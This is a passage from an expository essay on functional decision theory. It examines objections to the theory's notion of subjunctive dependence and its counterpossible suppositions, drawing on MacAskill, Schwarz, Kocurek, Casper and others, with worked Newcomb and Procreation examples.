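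At this point in his essay, MacAskill calls FDT a "promissory note". He imagines a defender who insists the prediction subjunctively depends on the agent's decision even though the predictor looks only at nationality. He says we can't assess that claim without an account of subjunctive dependence. The fairy tale example supports him, because two people could agree on every fact about Scottish childhoods and still disagree about whether the prediction depends on the decision.

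### From a regularity to a predictor in small steps

MacAskill also argues that no sharp line separates predictors from mere regularities. He starts with a physical process S, comparable to the smoking lesion, that makes people tend to one-box and also determines whether there is money in the opaque box. FDT recommends two-boxing in this case. He then changes the case so that S affects the money through a second agent, who looks at S, sees that it will make someone one-box, and fills that person's box. MacAskill presumes that FDT will now recommend one-boxing, because someone is making a prediction, and he finds it arbitrary that adding the second agent should change the recommendation.

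Vaniver doubts that the verdict changes. In the simplest graphs he can construct, S lies upstream of the agent's decision whether or not the second agent is there:

```
Without the second agent:
S → act
S → money

With the second agent:
S → act
S → second agent's prediction → money
```

Setting Fiona's output node changes her act but not S, so she takes both boxes in either case. A prediction matters to her only if the predictor bases it on something that depends on her output. This seems a good answer to the example, but it means that Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase for what depends on the agent's choice, "predictor-like things", is too broad.

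MacAskill's other version is harder to answer. He imagines a long series of Newcomb problems in which S gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent, until it is a full predictor. Somewhere in the series FDT must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing, and he finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change in S could make that difference.

Demski replies that every theory based on expected utility has thresholds. An option worth 1 is better than an option worth 0.999, and a very small change can reverse their order. CDT has thresholds too, because if a coin decides which of two causal structures an agent faces, a slight change in the coin's bias can reverse CDT's ranking of her options, even if her act remains as good a guide to the outcome as before. Vaniver compares this to a traveller choosing between two hotels. If the price of the more expensive one keeps falling by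 imperceptible amounts, at some point she switches to it.

These replies explain why a sudden change of act need not be troubling. When the traveller switches, the two hotels are equally good, so it hardly matters if she switches a little early or late. MacAskill's series is different if an arrow must be either present or absent. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $1,000 less than two-boxing when the arrow is absent and $979,000 more when it is present. One tiny change in S would therefore make the difference jump by $980,000, whereas a tiny change in a coin's bias changes expected values only slightly.

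Fiona could avoid the jump by averaging over graphs, as Soares and Levinstein suggest. Let *r* now be her credence that the arrow belongs in the graph. One-boxing then comes out ahead by *r* × $979,000 − (1 − *r*) × $1,000, which is 980,000*r* − 1,000 dollars. As before, it is the better choice if *r* is greater than 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1%, but its advantage grows steadily with *r*:

| Credence in the arrow | Advantage of one-boxing |
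|---|---|
| 0% | −$1,000 |
| 0.05% | −$510 |
| 0.102% | about $0 |
| 1% | $8,800 |
| 10% | $97,000 |
| 100% | $979,000 |

If Fiona's credence in the arrow rises gradually along MacAskill's series, the advantage of one-boxing also rises gradually, and she switches where the two options are equally good. She is then in the same position as the traveller.

However, Equation (4) takes a single graph, so the averaging is an addition to the theory. It also has the drawback that Fiona acts on very small chances of dependence. She switches very near the start of the series, at the first process that she thinks has even a one in 980 chance of depending on her output. She would also one-box against the gene unless she was about 99.9% sure that the gene did not depend on her output.

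Averaging also assumes that there is a fact for Fiona to be uncertain about. The bias of Demski's coin is a physical fact that she could estimate by tossing it. But if there is no fact about whether the arrow belongs in the graph, as MacAskill suspects, it is unclear what a 1% credence in the arrow would mean.

### Measuring dependence by correlation

Another way to avoid the jump is to keep one graph and let the arrow vary in strength. Yudkowsky and Soares already allow for this when they say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence. This approach requires a strength for each arrow, and the obvious measure is how well the two outputs correlate.

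Bentham's Bulldog argues that this measure turns FDT into updateless EDT. The agent would estimate how much money she should expect if she learned that her algorithm one-boxes. In the case of the gene, she would infer that she probably lacked it and that her box was probably full. She would therefore take one box, which is not what FDT is supposed to recommend.

He then tries counting only correlations with other algorithms, since neither a gene nor a cancer is an algorithm. But this restriction fails in a variant of the smoking lesion. In this variant, the lesion is harmless in itself, but an algorithm checks whether the agent has it. If she does, the algorithm damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her output correlates with the algorithm's, so she refrains from smoking, although smoking does her no harm.

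Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that doesn't rely on how well their outputs correlate. The measure must also ignore irrelevant resemblances, such as whether two people make similar jokes. He asks whether a change to his own algorithm would change his brother's, or whether a change to one version of the AI model Claude would change the next version. He doubts that anything could settle such questions, except when the algorithms' outputs correlate perfectly. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to his essay, leaves this objection for others to answer.

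There is more evidence to use than he suggests. A programmer can find a routine that two programs both use to make a choice, and can check whether a predictor's program calls the agent's code. Wei Dai relied on this second kind of link in 2009 when he first proposed updateless decision theory. Shared code is different from correlated outputs or a superficial resemblance. But these checks require code to read, and nobody can yet do the same for two brothers or for a perceptive person who predicts by instinct.

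### Two calculators and an economy

MacAskill's third argument is that there is no objective fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it displays −4 where the ordinary one displays 4, and 4 where the ordinary one displays −4, and so on for every number. If the dash means "minus" in the foreign country, the foreign calculator computes the answer and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If the dash marks positive numbers there, the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

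MacAskill thinks that only our choice of interpretation decides between these descriptions. The same would then be true of an agent and a predictor who simulates her, so whether Fiona should one-box or two-box would depend on how we interpret the symbols.

Armstrong answers that the two calculators are clearly *isomorphic*, meaning that relabelling can turn one into the other. In the same way, an agent's simulation might output "deux boîtes" where she outputs "two boxes", and she can still ask what happens if both outputs occur together. Whether the box is filled depends on how the predictor responds to the simulation, not on how anyone translates the words. Armstrong's answer seems right, and it makes the calculators the weakest of MacAskill's examples. Fiona's graph would have a node for the sum with an arrow to each display, so both displays would change if the sum did, and she would not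 need to decide whether they show the results of one algorithm or two.

But relabelling creates another problem, because it can make almost anything match. For a single decision with two possible outputs, someone could pair "one box" with an even number of minutes on a station clock and "two boxes" with an odd number. If Fiona takes one box at 10.42, the clock has matched her function on the only input that came up. MacAskill raises this worry on a larger scale. He says that most accounts of what it is for a physical process to compute something imply that very many processes run very many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to be isomorphic to Fiona's algorithm, she would have to suppose a different economy whenever she supposed a different output. Her estimate of the value of one-boxing would then include economic changes that have nothing to do with the boxes.

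A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay thinks the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation may solve this problem. For Chalmers, a process implements a computation only if its parts correspond to the parts of the computation and would also have gone through the right steps from other starting points. The clock fails this test because it would have shown the same time if Fiona had faced a different problem. The test rules out such coincidental matches, but a process can still pass it for more than one computation, and a predictor who uses a rough model of Fiona would not count as implementing her whole function.

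Bentham's Bulldog raises a puzzle for judging whether two algorithms are the same by their outputs. He imagines a prisoner's dilemma against someone who was psychologically identical to him until the dilemma began, and who defects. If he defects too, they seem to have run the same algorithm, so he should have cooperated. But if he cooperates, they ran different algorithms, so he should have defected. The puzzle arises only if the choices help determine whether the algorithms are the same. A functional decision theorist can avoid it by basing the arrow on how the two people reason, which is already settled when they choose. She then cannot treat a function simply as a list of inputs and outputs and compare the lists after the choices are made.

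Demski calls the indeterminacy "obviously a big challenge for FDT" and offers two replies. One is that a graph can be subjective. Bayesians already accept that a decision problem does not determine a unique prior, and logical counterfactuals could likewise depend on the agent's point of view. There would then be no need for an objective fact about the arrow. But agents who start from different priors often come to agree as they update on evidence, and no comparable process would bring agents with different logical graphs into agreement. Demski grants that more indeterminacy is still worse than less.

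His other reply is that he has other reasons to need facts about which computation a process runs. He thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on what its brain computes, and he uses such facts to reason about which of several observers he might be. If MacAskill denies that such facts exist, he has to give up this view of the mind. That matters to anyone who finds the view attractive, but not to someone who thinks that consciousness depends on biology. Even if the facts exist, they might determine whether a system suffers but not whether a crude predictor's guess depends on Fiona's output. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must not let unrelated processes match the agent's function, and regards this as one of the main obstacles to finding one.

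### Changing the agent's source code

In 2020 the AI researcher Stephen Casper proposed a definition of subjunctive dependence that does not mention sameness of function. He suggested that a prediction depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that nobody could break by choosing the agent's source code. He thinks of decision theory as the problem of what source code one should be running, and describes FDT as the result of using CDT to choose the code with which to enter a Newcomb problem.

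This test gives clear results for the examples so far. If someone gave an English agent the code of a one-boxer, the predictor who uses nationality would still expect her to two-box. The correlation breaks, so the prediction does not depend on her function. If the predictor is going to simulate the agent, new code will also change the simulation, so the correlation survives. One objection is that people cannot choose their own source code. Casper answers that they can adopt new habits and ways of thinking. Another objection is that the choice of code must itself come from some code, which could lead to a regress.

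The test depends on when the change is made. If an engineer rewrites the agent after the predictor has left, even a perfect simulation will no longer match her. Casper therefore has to imagine the code being chosen before the prediction. This is a problem in the prisoner's dilemma between twins, where neither twin examines the other. If the engineer gives one twin new code, the other acts as before no matter when the change is made, so by this test the twin's act does not depend on the agent's, and Fiona would defect. The updateless version of CDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe has the same limitation.

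A published critique of Casper's definition objects that subjunctive dependence is not always about prediction. It also argues that the original criterion, on which two systems compute the same function, covers more than Casper supposed. In its example, the predictor runs no model of the agent. She has watched the agent play 100 earlier games and predicts one-boxing if the agent one-boxed in more than half of them. The critique puts a node for the agent's decision procedure at the top of the graph, with arrows to her present choice and to all her earlier ones:

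```
decision procedure → earlier choices → prediction → box B
decision procedure → present choice
```

If the procedure returns "two boxes", the agent has always two-boxed and gets $1,000. If it returns "one box", she has always one-boxed and gets $1,000,000. According to the critique, an FDT agent who knew the predictor's method could do better still by one-boxing slightly more than half the time. The predictor would always fill the box, and the agent's average winnings would approach $1,000,500.

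The example shows that an agent's function can influence a prediction even if the predictor simulates no one. But the two calculations use different graphs. In the first, one node controls all 101 choices, so they must be the same. In the second, the agent one-boxes in some games and two-boxes in others, so different games need different nodes. If she remembers her record, equation (4) supports the second graph, because the output node depends on what she has observed. In the last game she would then find no arrow from her present output to the prediction, and she would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares left open whether earlier choices like these count as the same decision as the present one, in their example of someone deciding whether to go to the gym.

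Casper accepted much of the criticism and said he had argued against a definition closer to MacAskill's than to Yudkowsky and Soares's. He still preferred his own definition for an agent who can change her strategy between games, because it makes clear that the prediction does not depend on her present choice. His critic replied that in that case there would be only partial dependence or none under either definition.

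Another participant in the discussion of the critique made a more basic objection, that logical graphs lack a kind of rule that causal graphs have. In Pearl's framework, each variable's value is determined by the variables that point to it, together with chance. Someone with a causal graph and these rules can work out what data to expect, and can find out that the graph is wrong if the data differ. According to the objection, no comparable rule leads from a logical graph to the truth values of its propositions. Those values follow from the axioms of mathematics, regardless of the arrows in the graph.

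In a later exchange, the same critic asked when one function causes another, if a function is only a set of input-output pairs. One reply was that the foreign calculator does the same calculation as the ordinary one and then changes the sign, so both depend on the shared step. But one could equally say that the ordinary calculator removes the sign from the foreign calculator's answer. Fiona doesn't need a direction of dependence between the two displays, since both are downstream of the sum, but she does need one between her output node and everything else, because the do operator changes only what is downstream.

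Despite the objection, Fiona can use a small graph that someone has given her. In Newcomb's problem, the graph specifies that the prediction matches her output 99% of the time, which is all she needs to compare her options. The missing rule for constructing a graph matters when two people have drawn different graphs and want to know which is wrong. The critic thinks the problem is easy to solve for physical computations, where someone can trace how a program produces its output, but that defenders of FDT want logical dependence to cover much more. For example, they want it to link an agent's choice to a search for proofs about that choice, although the two computations have little in common.

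### Matches that someone could build and check

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* concedes that FDT as originally stated relies on an undefined notion of sameness between algorithms. It deliberately leaves that notion undefined and proposes a version in which the agent looks for matches that she can establish by ordinary means. She first works out CDT's recommendation as a default. She then searches the world for processes that are probably isomorphic to her own decision process. For each candidate, she finds the policy that would do best if the other process followed it too, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real. She adopts the best of these policies if it beats the default, and otherwise keeps the default.

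The essay gives a definition of a match. Let *f* be the agent's function and *g* the function that some other process computes. They are isomorphic if there is a reversible relabelling φ of inputs and outputs such that:

```
g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))
```

Relabelling the input and then applying *g* must give the same result as applying *f* and then relabelling the output. For MacAskill's calculators, the relabelling φ keeps the inputs the same and switches the sign of the outputs. The relabelling doesn't have to cover every input. Two negotiators from the same culture might match only in how they respond to a low offer, which is enough if only a low offer matters.

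To find matches, the agent can compare code, run two programs on many inputs to see whether their outputs ever differ, or check a supposed predictor's record. The essay recommends randomised trials to determine whether a predictor follows the agent's decision process or only something that correlates with it, such as a gene. This approach combines the strengths of the earlier proposals, because comparing code reveals the match between twins, which Casper's test misses, and the trials show when a predictor relies on nationality.

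The essay accepts MacAskill's point about sudden changes of verdict and says that there are several of them, in different directions:

| Predictor | Is there a match the agent can use? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by nationality or a gene | No | Take both boxes |
| A perceptive person who goes by instinct | A limited one | Usually take both boxes |
| Simulates the agent | Yes | Take one box |
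| Simulates an agent who can tell whether she is in the simulation | Yes | Take one box in the simulation and both in reality |

The verdict about the perceptive person is hard to reconcile with the procedure. If the person's instinct picks up enough of the agent's reasoning to make a full box even one percentage point more likely when the agent one-boxes, she gains $10,000 on average and gives up $1,000, so she should one-box. The gene case has a similar problem. The procedure weights each match by its probability, and with a 99% predictor, a probability of about one in 980 would be enough for one-boxing. The agent two-boxes only because the search excludes the gene, whose match isn't "likely-true". The essay doesn't say how likely a match must be, so the result depends on an unstated cut-off applied before the weighting.

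The essay says that the agent should consider only matches she can *exploit*, meaning that she understands how a different policy would change the other process and make her better off. Nobody has yet proposed such a match between a person's brain and the US economy, which is a sensible reason for a practical agent to ignore the possibility. But this restriction departs from Yudkowsky and Soares, who require the agent to change everything that depends on her output, whether or not she can profit from it. It also makes the arrows depend on the agent, since the essay accepts that agents with different abilities to find matches will legitimately decide differently.

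Once the agent has found a match, she assumes under this procedure that choosing her own policy also sets the policy of the other process. The essay compares this step to a do operator that acts on both functions at once, and acknowledges that a predictor could defeat it by rewarding the agent for choosing her second-best option. The search can establish that a simulation and the agent both return "one box", but to compare her options, she must still work out what else would be true if both returned "two boxes".

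## Supposing that a function gives an output it does not give

Even if Fiona's graph correctly shows every process that computes or represents her function, she still has to suppose, for each act, that the function returns that act. All but one of these suppositions are mathematically false. In his referee report, Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares say very little about how her probabilities should change when she supposes such a thing. As far as he knows, nobody has a good model of supposing something impossible.

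### What follows from a falsehood

Mathematicians often suppose a falsehood to refute it. To prove that there is no largest prime number, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together and add one. The result would have to be a prime larger than the largest prime. They accept whatever they can derive from the supposition until they reach a contradiction like this one, and then they reject the supposition.

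In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If Fiona's suppositions work the same way, Schwarz says, "FDT is doomed". When her function in fact returns "one box", supposing that it returns "two boxes" would imply that box B is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square, so she could not put a value on two-boxing.

Some philosophers accept that every counterpossible is true, whatever its second half says. Alexander Kocurek calls this view *vacuism* in *Counterpossibles* (2021), a survey of the debate, and reports an argument for it by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A student answers "11" when asked for 5 + 7. The claim that she would have been right if 5 + 7 were 13 sounds false. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps of this kind 0 would be 1. Since she gave 0 right answers, she would then have given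 1.

Opponents reply that if 5 + 7 were 13, the laws of arithmetic would be different, so nobody can rely on the usual ones inside the supposition. This blocks Williamson's argument, but Fiona still needs some arithmetic, because she has to work out what a predictor's computer would print, and the computer does arithmetic too. She needs a supposition under which only the calculation of her function changes and the computer's other calculations come out as usual.

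Computer science has a case where a similar supposition seems to work. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Nor can any algorithm determine, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid. But the second problem would be solvable if the first were. The philosopher Matthias Jenny argues that computer scientists need such counterpossibles to understand how one unsolvable problem relates to another. His example is closer to FDT than the one about primes, because it supposes that an impossible algorithm exists, yet not every conclusion follows. But FDT has no substitute for its supposition, whereas computer scientists can also say what they mean by describing a program that can look up the answers to the first problem.

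MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the supposition would take Fiona too far from the actual world. He thinks that in the closest world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, the laws of nature would have to be different, because they rely on mathematics. Either mathematics as a whole would be radically different there, or every mathematical proposition would be true. In both cases he imagines a world without atoms or electrons, and so without value. If he is right, every output except the one Fiona's function really gives leads to a worthless world, so her real output would win almost any comparison, whether it was "one box" or "two boxes".

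MacAskill takes the supposition literally and keeps the rules of arithmetic as they are. Jack Thompson, in *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, lists other things that "6288 + 1048 ≠ 7336" could mean and asks the parallel question about FDT:

| What changes | In the sum | In "FDT returns two boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| The fact, while the rules stay the same | 0 ≠ 0, and no number equals itself | FDT's definition stays the same but the laws of logic differ |
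| One entry | Addition is normal except for 6288 and 1048 | FDT gives a different output on this one input |
| The operation | "+" stands for something like subtraction | FDT follows a different procedure |
| A name | "1048" refers to another number | "FDT" refers to another function |

Fiona seems to need the second reading, since she wants to change one output and nothing else about the function. But it is hard to change one output without affecting the function's other properties. If only the sum of 6288 and 1048 changes, then (1 + 6288) + 1047 is still 7336 but 6288 + (1 + 1047) is not, so the result of addition now depends on how the numbers are grouped.

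Thompson also speculates about using explosion, the rule that everything follows from a contradiction, to find the right act. Fiona would discard any supposed world in which someone could prove 0 = 1, leaving only the act that FDT really recommends. He thinks this probably won't work, partly because nobody has written FDT as a formal system in which to look for such proofs. The idea also seems circular. If Fiona's function returned "two boxes", two-boxing would survive the test, so the test gives no reason for the function to return one act rather than another.

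### The function's other outputs

If FDT in fact returns B in one problem and B′ in another, can Fiona keep the second output fixed when she supposes that the first is A? Schwarz warns that if she cannot, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different kind of problem.

For example, imagine that Fiona can take either $5 or $10 today and will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow. A function that takes the larger sum today might also take both boxes tomorrow. If she supposes that both outputs change together, taking the $10 gains her an extra $5 today and loses her $979,000 in expectation tomorrow. She would therefore take the $5, which is absurd.

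Yudkowsky and Soares cannot avoid this by keeping all the other outputs fixed. In their gym example, supposing that the agent goes today has to mean supposing that the agent also goes next week. But in the transparent boxes problem, Fiona varies her output for a full box and keeps her output for an empty box fixed. Equation (4) gives each input its own output node, so the answer to Schwarz's question depends on the arrows between these nodes, which someone has to draw before Fiona can use the equation.

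Schwarz adds that philosophers understand suppositions about particular events at particular times relatively well. To suppose that someone struck a match at noon, one can keep history as it was until just before noon and apply the laws of nature from there. But the supposition that a function returns "two boxes" on some input concerns every time and place where anything has used the function, so there is no obvious moment at which the imagined history should depart from the real one. Schwarz says there are no good models for general suppositions like this, even when what they suppose is possible.

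### Whether the probabilities stay coherent

Fiona presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic while she supposes a different output, since otherwise she might start to wonder whether 0 = 1. But elementary arithmetic entails her function's actual output. She would then be certain of some premises and also certain that something they entail is false. Probabilities cannot behave like this, because whatever follows from a certainty must itself be certain. Schwarz concludes that her revised probabilities are arguably not probabilities in the classical sense.

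This undercuts an argument that Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from James Joyce. Joyce proved a *representation theorem*, which shows that an agent whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain conditions will want to maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it applies to FDT as well as CDT. The theorem leaves open what an agent thinks would happen if she acted differently, and they hold that CDT and FDT differ only on this.

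According to Schwarz, FDT conflicts with the theorem's first two conditions, which are that probabilities must stay coherent when the agent supposes an act, and that when she supposes an act, she must suppose that she performs it. In a blackmail case, if Fiona's function returned "refuse", the blackmailer would probably leave her alone, and she would have nothing to refuse. So the value FDT assigns to refusing depends partly on scenarios in which nobody refuses anything.

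A functional decision theorist could try to meet the second condition by treating the output, rather than the act, as the option. If the function returns "refuse", it certainly returns "refuse". But Fiona's options would then be mathematical propositions, at most one of which is true, so the coherence problem would remain. Schwarz objects because Yudkowsky and Soares claim to have a representation theorem, not because he thinks a decision theory must have one.

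Equation (4) is less prone to incoherence than this suggests. When Fiona sets her output node to "two boxes" in her graph for Newcomb's problem, box B is full with probability 0.01 and empty with probability 0.99. These add up to 1, as they do after any intervention. The *do* operator sets the node like any other variable, whether or not its new value contradicts arithmetic. A contradiction appears only when someone reads the variables as mathematical statements and works out what they entail. But in that sense Fiona is incoherent before she supposes anything, because Yudkowsky and Soares allow her to give 7336 most, but not all, of the probability, while the axioms of arithmetic entail that 7336 is the answer.

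A more general reply comes from Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, a 2024 conference paper. Kocurek is a causal decision theorist, but he thinks that FDT's problem with counterpossibles is solvable. He writes the theory without a graph:

```
FDT(Δ, a) = sum over s of  P( s ‖ δ recommends a ) · V(a, s)
```

Here Δ is the agent's decision situation, δ is her decision function, *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, and V(a, s) is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*. The double bar means "on the supposition that". The agent revises her probabilities by *imaging*, which Kocurek explains in terms of what would be the case if the supposition were true.

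He illustrates the problem with an agent who supposes a plain contradiction, A ∧ ¬A ("A and not A"):

```
P( A ∧ ¬A ‖ A ∧ ¬A ) = 1
so    P( A ‖ A ∧ ¬A ) = 1    and    P( ¬A ‖ A ∧ ¬A ) = 1
but   P( ¬A ‖ A ∧ ¬A ) should be 1 − P( A ‖ A ∧ ¬A ) = 0
```

Kocurek answers that theorists use "not" to state the laws of probability, while the agent uses it in her own thoughts, and the two meanings can differ. An intuitionist, for example, rejects the classical law that every statement is either true or not true, so she may be less than certain of "A or not A" as she understands "not". A classical theorist can still describe her with ordinary probabilities, because as the theorist understands "not", the degree to which she accepts a statement and the degree to which she falls short of accepting it add up to one.

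He therefore keeps ∧ and ¬ for the agent and gives the theorist ∩ and −, which always have their classical meaning. On the supposition A ∧ ¬A, the probability of A ∧ ¬A is 1, but the probability of A ∩ −A is 0. The laws of probability hold for the theorist's symbols even though the agent is imagining that a contradiction is true.

This seems enough to give Fiona a coherent set of probabilities for calculating an average, but it doesn't determine which probabilities she should use. When her function returns "two boxes", box B is probably empty under one coherent set and probably full under another. Kocurek also doesn't discuss Joyce's theorem, whose second condition FDT would still fail in blackmail cases.

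### Three kinds of account

Kocurek lists three families of theories that could tell Fiona what would be true if her function returned something else.

*Similarity* accounts add impossible worlds to the usual treatment of counterfactuals, on which "if A were true, B would be" means that B is true in the closest possible worlds where A is. Such an account would order impossible worlds for Fiona by their closeness to the actual one. Suppose that she is in fact a one-boxer and box B is full. In one impossible world where her function returns "two boxes", the predictor has left the box empty. In another such world, the box is still full. FDT needs the first to be closer, although the second has the same money in the box as the actual world. The ordering must therefore give more weight to a match between function and prediction than to the contents of a box. According to Kocurek's survey, philosophers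 who defend impossible worlds often leave such questions partly to context.

*Grounding* accounts extend causal models by adding nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise. They would give Fiona a graph of what depends on what, which is the kind of input equation (4) needs. But allowing a node for her function does not determine which arrows lead out of it. Kocurek suggests that arguably no single graph or similarity ordering works in every case.

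He calls the third family *counterconventional*. On these accounts, a counterpossible changes how we interpret some of our words. His survey gives the example "If Pluto were a planet, dozens of other objects would also be planets". This is true if we suppose a different definition of "planet", which is why astronomers changed theirs. It is false if we keep our definition and suppose that Pluto is bigger. To evaluate a counterpossible, Fiona would consider pairs of an interpretation and a world that make its first half true, and check whether they also make its second half true.

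Kocurek prefers this approach because people already know how to consider other interpretations, which would explain how they can know that a counterpossible is true. But reinterpreting the sentence "my function returns two boxes" doesn't by itself take the money out of box B. Fiona can choose an interpretation and a world that make the sentence true, whether the box in that world is full or empty. Kocurek says that only "reasonable" interpretations count and that context determines which ones are reasonable. He admits that in this sense the problem of counterpossibles "lingers". For Newcomb's problem, the context would have to rule out the combinations in which the prediction fails to match, as the arrow does in Fiona's graph.

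He also suggests that artificial agents could learn which graphs or orderings earn them the most in a range of typical situations. But an agent's success is not independent evidence for FDT if its graph or ordering was chosen because it earns the most.

### Supposing something that could be true

Fiona may not need to suppose anything impossible. Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares don't let her suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This may be false, but it is not mathematically false, since some possible agents choose A. These agents might not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that should matter. To him, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume that an FDT agent is certain she follows FDT and remains certain whatever she supposes. He guesses that they have a reason but says they don't give it.

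Kocurek makes a similar proposal more precise by distinguishing two meanings of "my decision function". It can mean the particular function that Fiona in fact has, which he writes δ, or whichever function she has in the world under discussion, which he writes δ̂. Similarly, the number of planets, which is eight, could have been seven, although eight could not have been seven. If "δ recommends two boxes" is false, it is impossible, but "δ̂ recommends two boxes" can be false without being impossible, because Fiona has a different function in other worlds.

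According to Kocurek, δ̂ is arguably enough to get the verdicts FDT's supporters want. Fiona still takes one box in Newcomb's problem, smokes in the smoking lesion problem and stays in Damascus. He also thinks δ̂ suits most people better, because they can't see their own decision-making well enough to know which function describes it, and their suppositions should reflect this uncertainty.

The impossible supposition becomes unavoidable only if the agent satisfies a condition that he calls *Counterfactual Robustness*:

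```
P( δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ recommends a )  =  P( δ̂ = δ ‖ δ recommends a )  =  1
```

Whichever act the agent supposes her function recommends, she is certain that she would still have the function she actually has. This holds whether she thinks of that function as δ or as "whichever function I have". So if she supposes that whichever function she has recommends two boxes, she must also suppose that δ recommends two boxes. With some modest further assumptions, the two suppositions give the same results.

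Most people don't satisfy this condition. Kocurek imagines exceptions, such as someone who learns her decision function through years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or a decision theorist who is certain she would follow her favourite theory whatever it recommended. He thinks the condition may be more reasonable for artificial agents, which might have access to their own source code and for which FDT was first developed.

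However, knowing one's source code does not seem to be enough. A woman who knows how tall she is can still suppose that she had been taller. An artificial agent that knows its code can also suppose that it had been running different code, and Counterfactual Robustness requires it not to. The condition concerns what the agent keeps fixed when it supposes something, so Schwarz's question about why it should keep this fixed applies to machines too.

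People sometimes hold a program fixed and let mathematics change. Kocurek's survey describes an example by the philosopher David Vander Laan. A student writes a program that looks for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The sentence "If this program printed 'Contradiction!', Peano arithmetic would be consistent" sounds false. Yet the program could print the word because the computer had malfunctioned, and arithmetic would still be consistent. People who hear the sentence as false assume that the program works as written, even though this means imagining an impossible situation when a possible one was available. Under FDT, Fiona has to treat her own program the same way. The example makes her supposition seem less strange, but it doesn't show that she should make it when making a decision.

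### Whether the prediction still matches

Yudkowsky and Soares had already rejected a theory of this kind, which they call FDT′, where the agent imagines using a different function. They objected that Newcomb's predictor studied the agent's real function, *d*, so to keep the prediction matched to her act, she would again have to suppose that *d* behaved differently.

Whether the objection also applies to Kocurek's version depends on when Fiona imagines getting the other function. If she imagines getting it just before choosing, the predictor has already studied *d* and the contents of box B stay the same, so she takes both boxes, as Carl does. If she imagines having had it all along, the predictor studied the other function, and that function caused the prediction in the ordinary way. She then takes one box without having to suppose anything impossible.

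Kocurek takes the second view and puts the output of the agent's algorithm upstream of the decision, as a common cause of the decision and the prediction. The objection to FDT′ therefore does not defeat his version in Newcomb's problem. His version also handles the smoking lesion, because having a different function all along would not have changed whether Fiona had the lesion. A causal graph is enough for both problems if it includes a node for the function she has and she intervenes on that node. In MacDermott and colleagues' updateless CDT, the agent also intervenes on such a node.

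The objection does apply to Kocurek's version in the prisoner's dilemma between twins, which is not among the three problems he discusses. As with Casper's test, changing Fiona's function leaves her twin's unchanged, so she would defect. To cooperate, she has to suppose that both of them had always had a different function.

This too is possible, since there could have been twins with a different function. So avoiding the impossible supposition is easier than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Fiona can always suppose that a different function replaces her real one wherever it matters. But she needs a list of those places, which the arrows from her output node were supposed to provide.

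### The father in Procreation

Schwarz's Procreation case shows how much can depend on the list. In it, a woman is deciding whether to have children, and her father probably used FDT to make the same decision. Schwarz objects that under FDT she has to consider more than the consequences of her own dispositions. She has to suppose that FDT *in general* recommends childlessness, which changes her father's decision as well as hers.

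*Defending Functional Decision Theory*, a reply to FDT's critics, assigns numbers to the case. A life without children is worth $1,000,000 to her, a life with children is worth $100,000, and never existing is worth nothing. There is a 99% chance that her father did whatever FDT recommends. If she supposes that FDT in general recommends having children, she exists with probability 0.99, for an expected value of $99,000. If she supposes that it recommends childlessness, she exists with probability 0.01, for an expected value of $10,000. She has children because the first value is higher.

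Now suppose instead that she considers only what kind of agent she herself is. Her father keeps the function he had, and she exists either way:

| What she supposes | Have children | Remain childless | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT in general recommends the act | $99,000 | $10,000 | Have children |
| She herself is disposed to choose the act | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | Remain childless |

The verdict reverses although nothing about her family has changed. The second line of the table assumes that she imagines having a different disposition while keeping its source the same. If she inherited her disposition and reasoned back to its source, she might have to imagine a different disposition for her father too, but neither CDT nor FDT involves reasoning backwards in this way.

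Equation (4) does not clearly require the general supposition that Schwarz attributes to FDT. Its output node stands for what FDT returns on Fiona's inputs, which include her beliefs and desires. Her father had different beliefs, so his output node would be different even if he faced "the exact same choice" in the everyday sense. Yudkowsky and Soares could connect the two nodes or leave them separate. If they connect them, it is hard to know where to stop. A commenter below Schwarz's post points out that the father might have reasoned about the grandfather, and so on back through the family. The commenter assumes the connection is perfect and concludes that the story is inconsistent. Schwarz replies that he meant the connection to be imperfect.

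*Defending Functional Decision Theory* objects that the case is unfair, because an FDT agent shares her father's theory and a CDT agent does not. It offers a variant, Procreation*, in which the father followed "my very decision procedure", whichever procedure the agent has. In this variant, FDT agents have children and live miserably, while CDT agents remain childless and almost certainly never exist. The variant answers Schwarz's claim that FDT agents do worse, at least for anyone who counts the agents who are never born, but it does not settle which supposition a daughter should make. She can suppose that she and her father both had a different procedure, or that she alone did, and both scenarios are possible.

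### Leong's proposal to drop information

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong (2019) tries to make every supposition consistent. He objects that FDT requires asking what the world would be like if *f*(*x*) were *b* when it is really *a*, which strictly makes no sense. He thinks the question should be about an altered model of the world that describes a world that could have existed.

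CDT fails this test too, in his view. If an agent using CDT is about to defect and imagines cooperating, she pictures someone who was the defecting kind until the last moment and then "magically" cooperates. Leong regards this as a useful shortcut, because rewriting her whole past to fit the new choice would take a great deal of work and usually wouldn't change the answer. It does change the answer in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor examined her past self.

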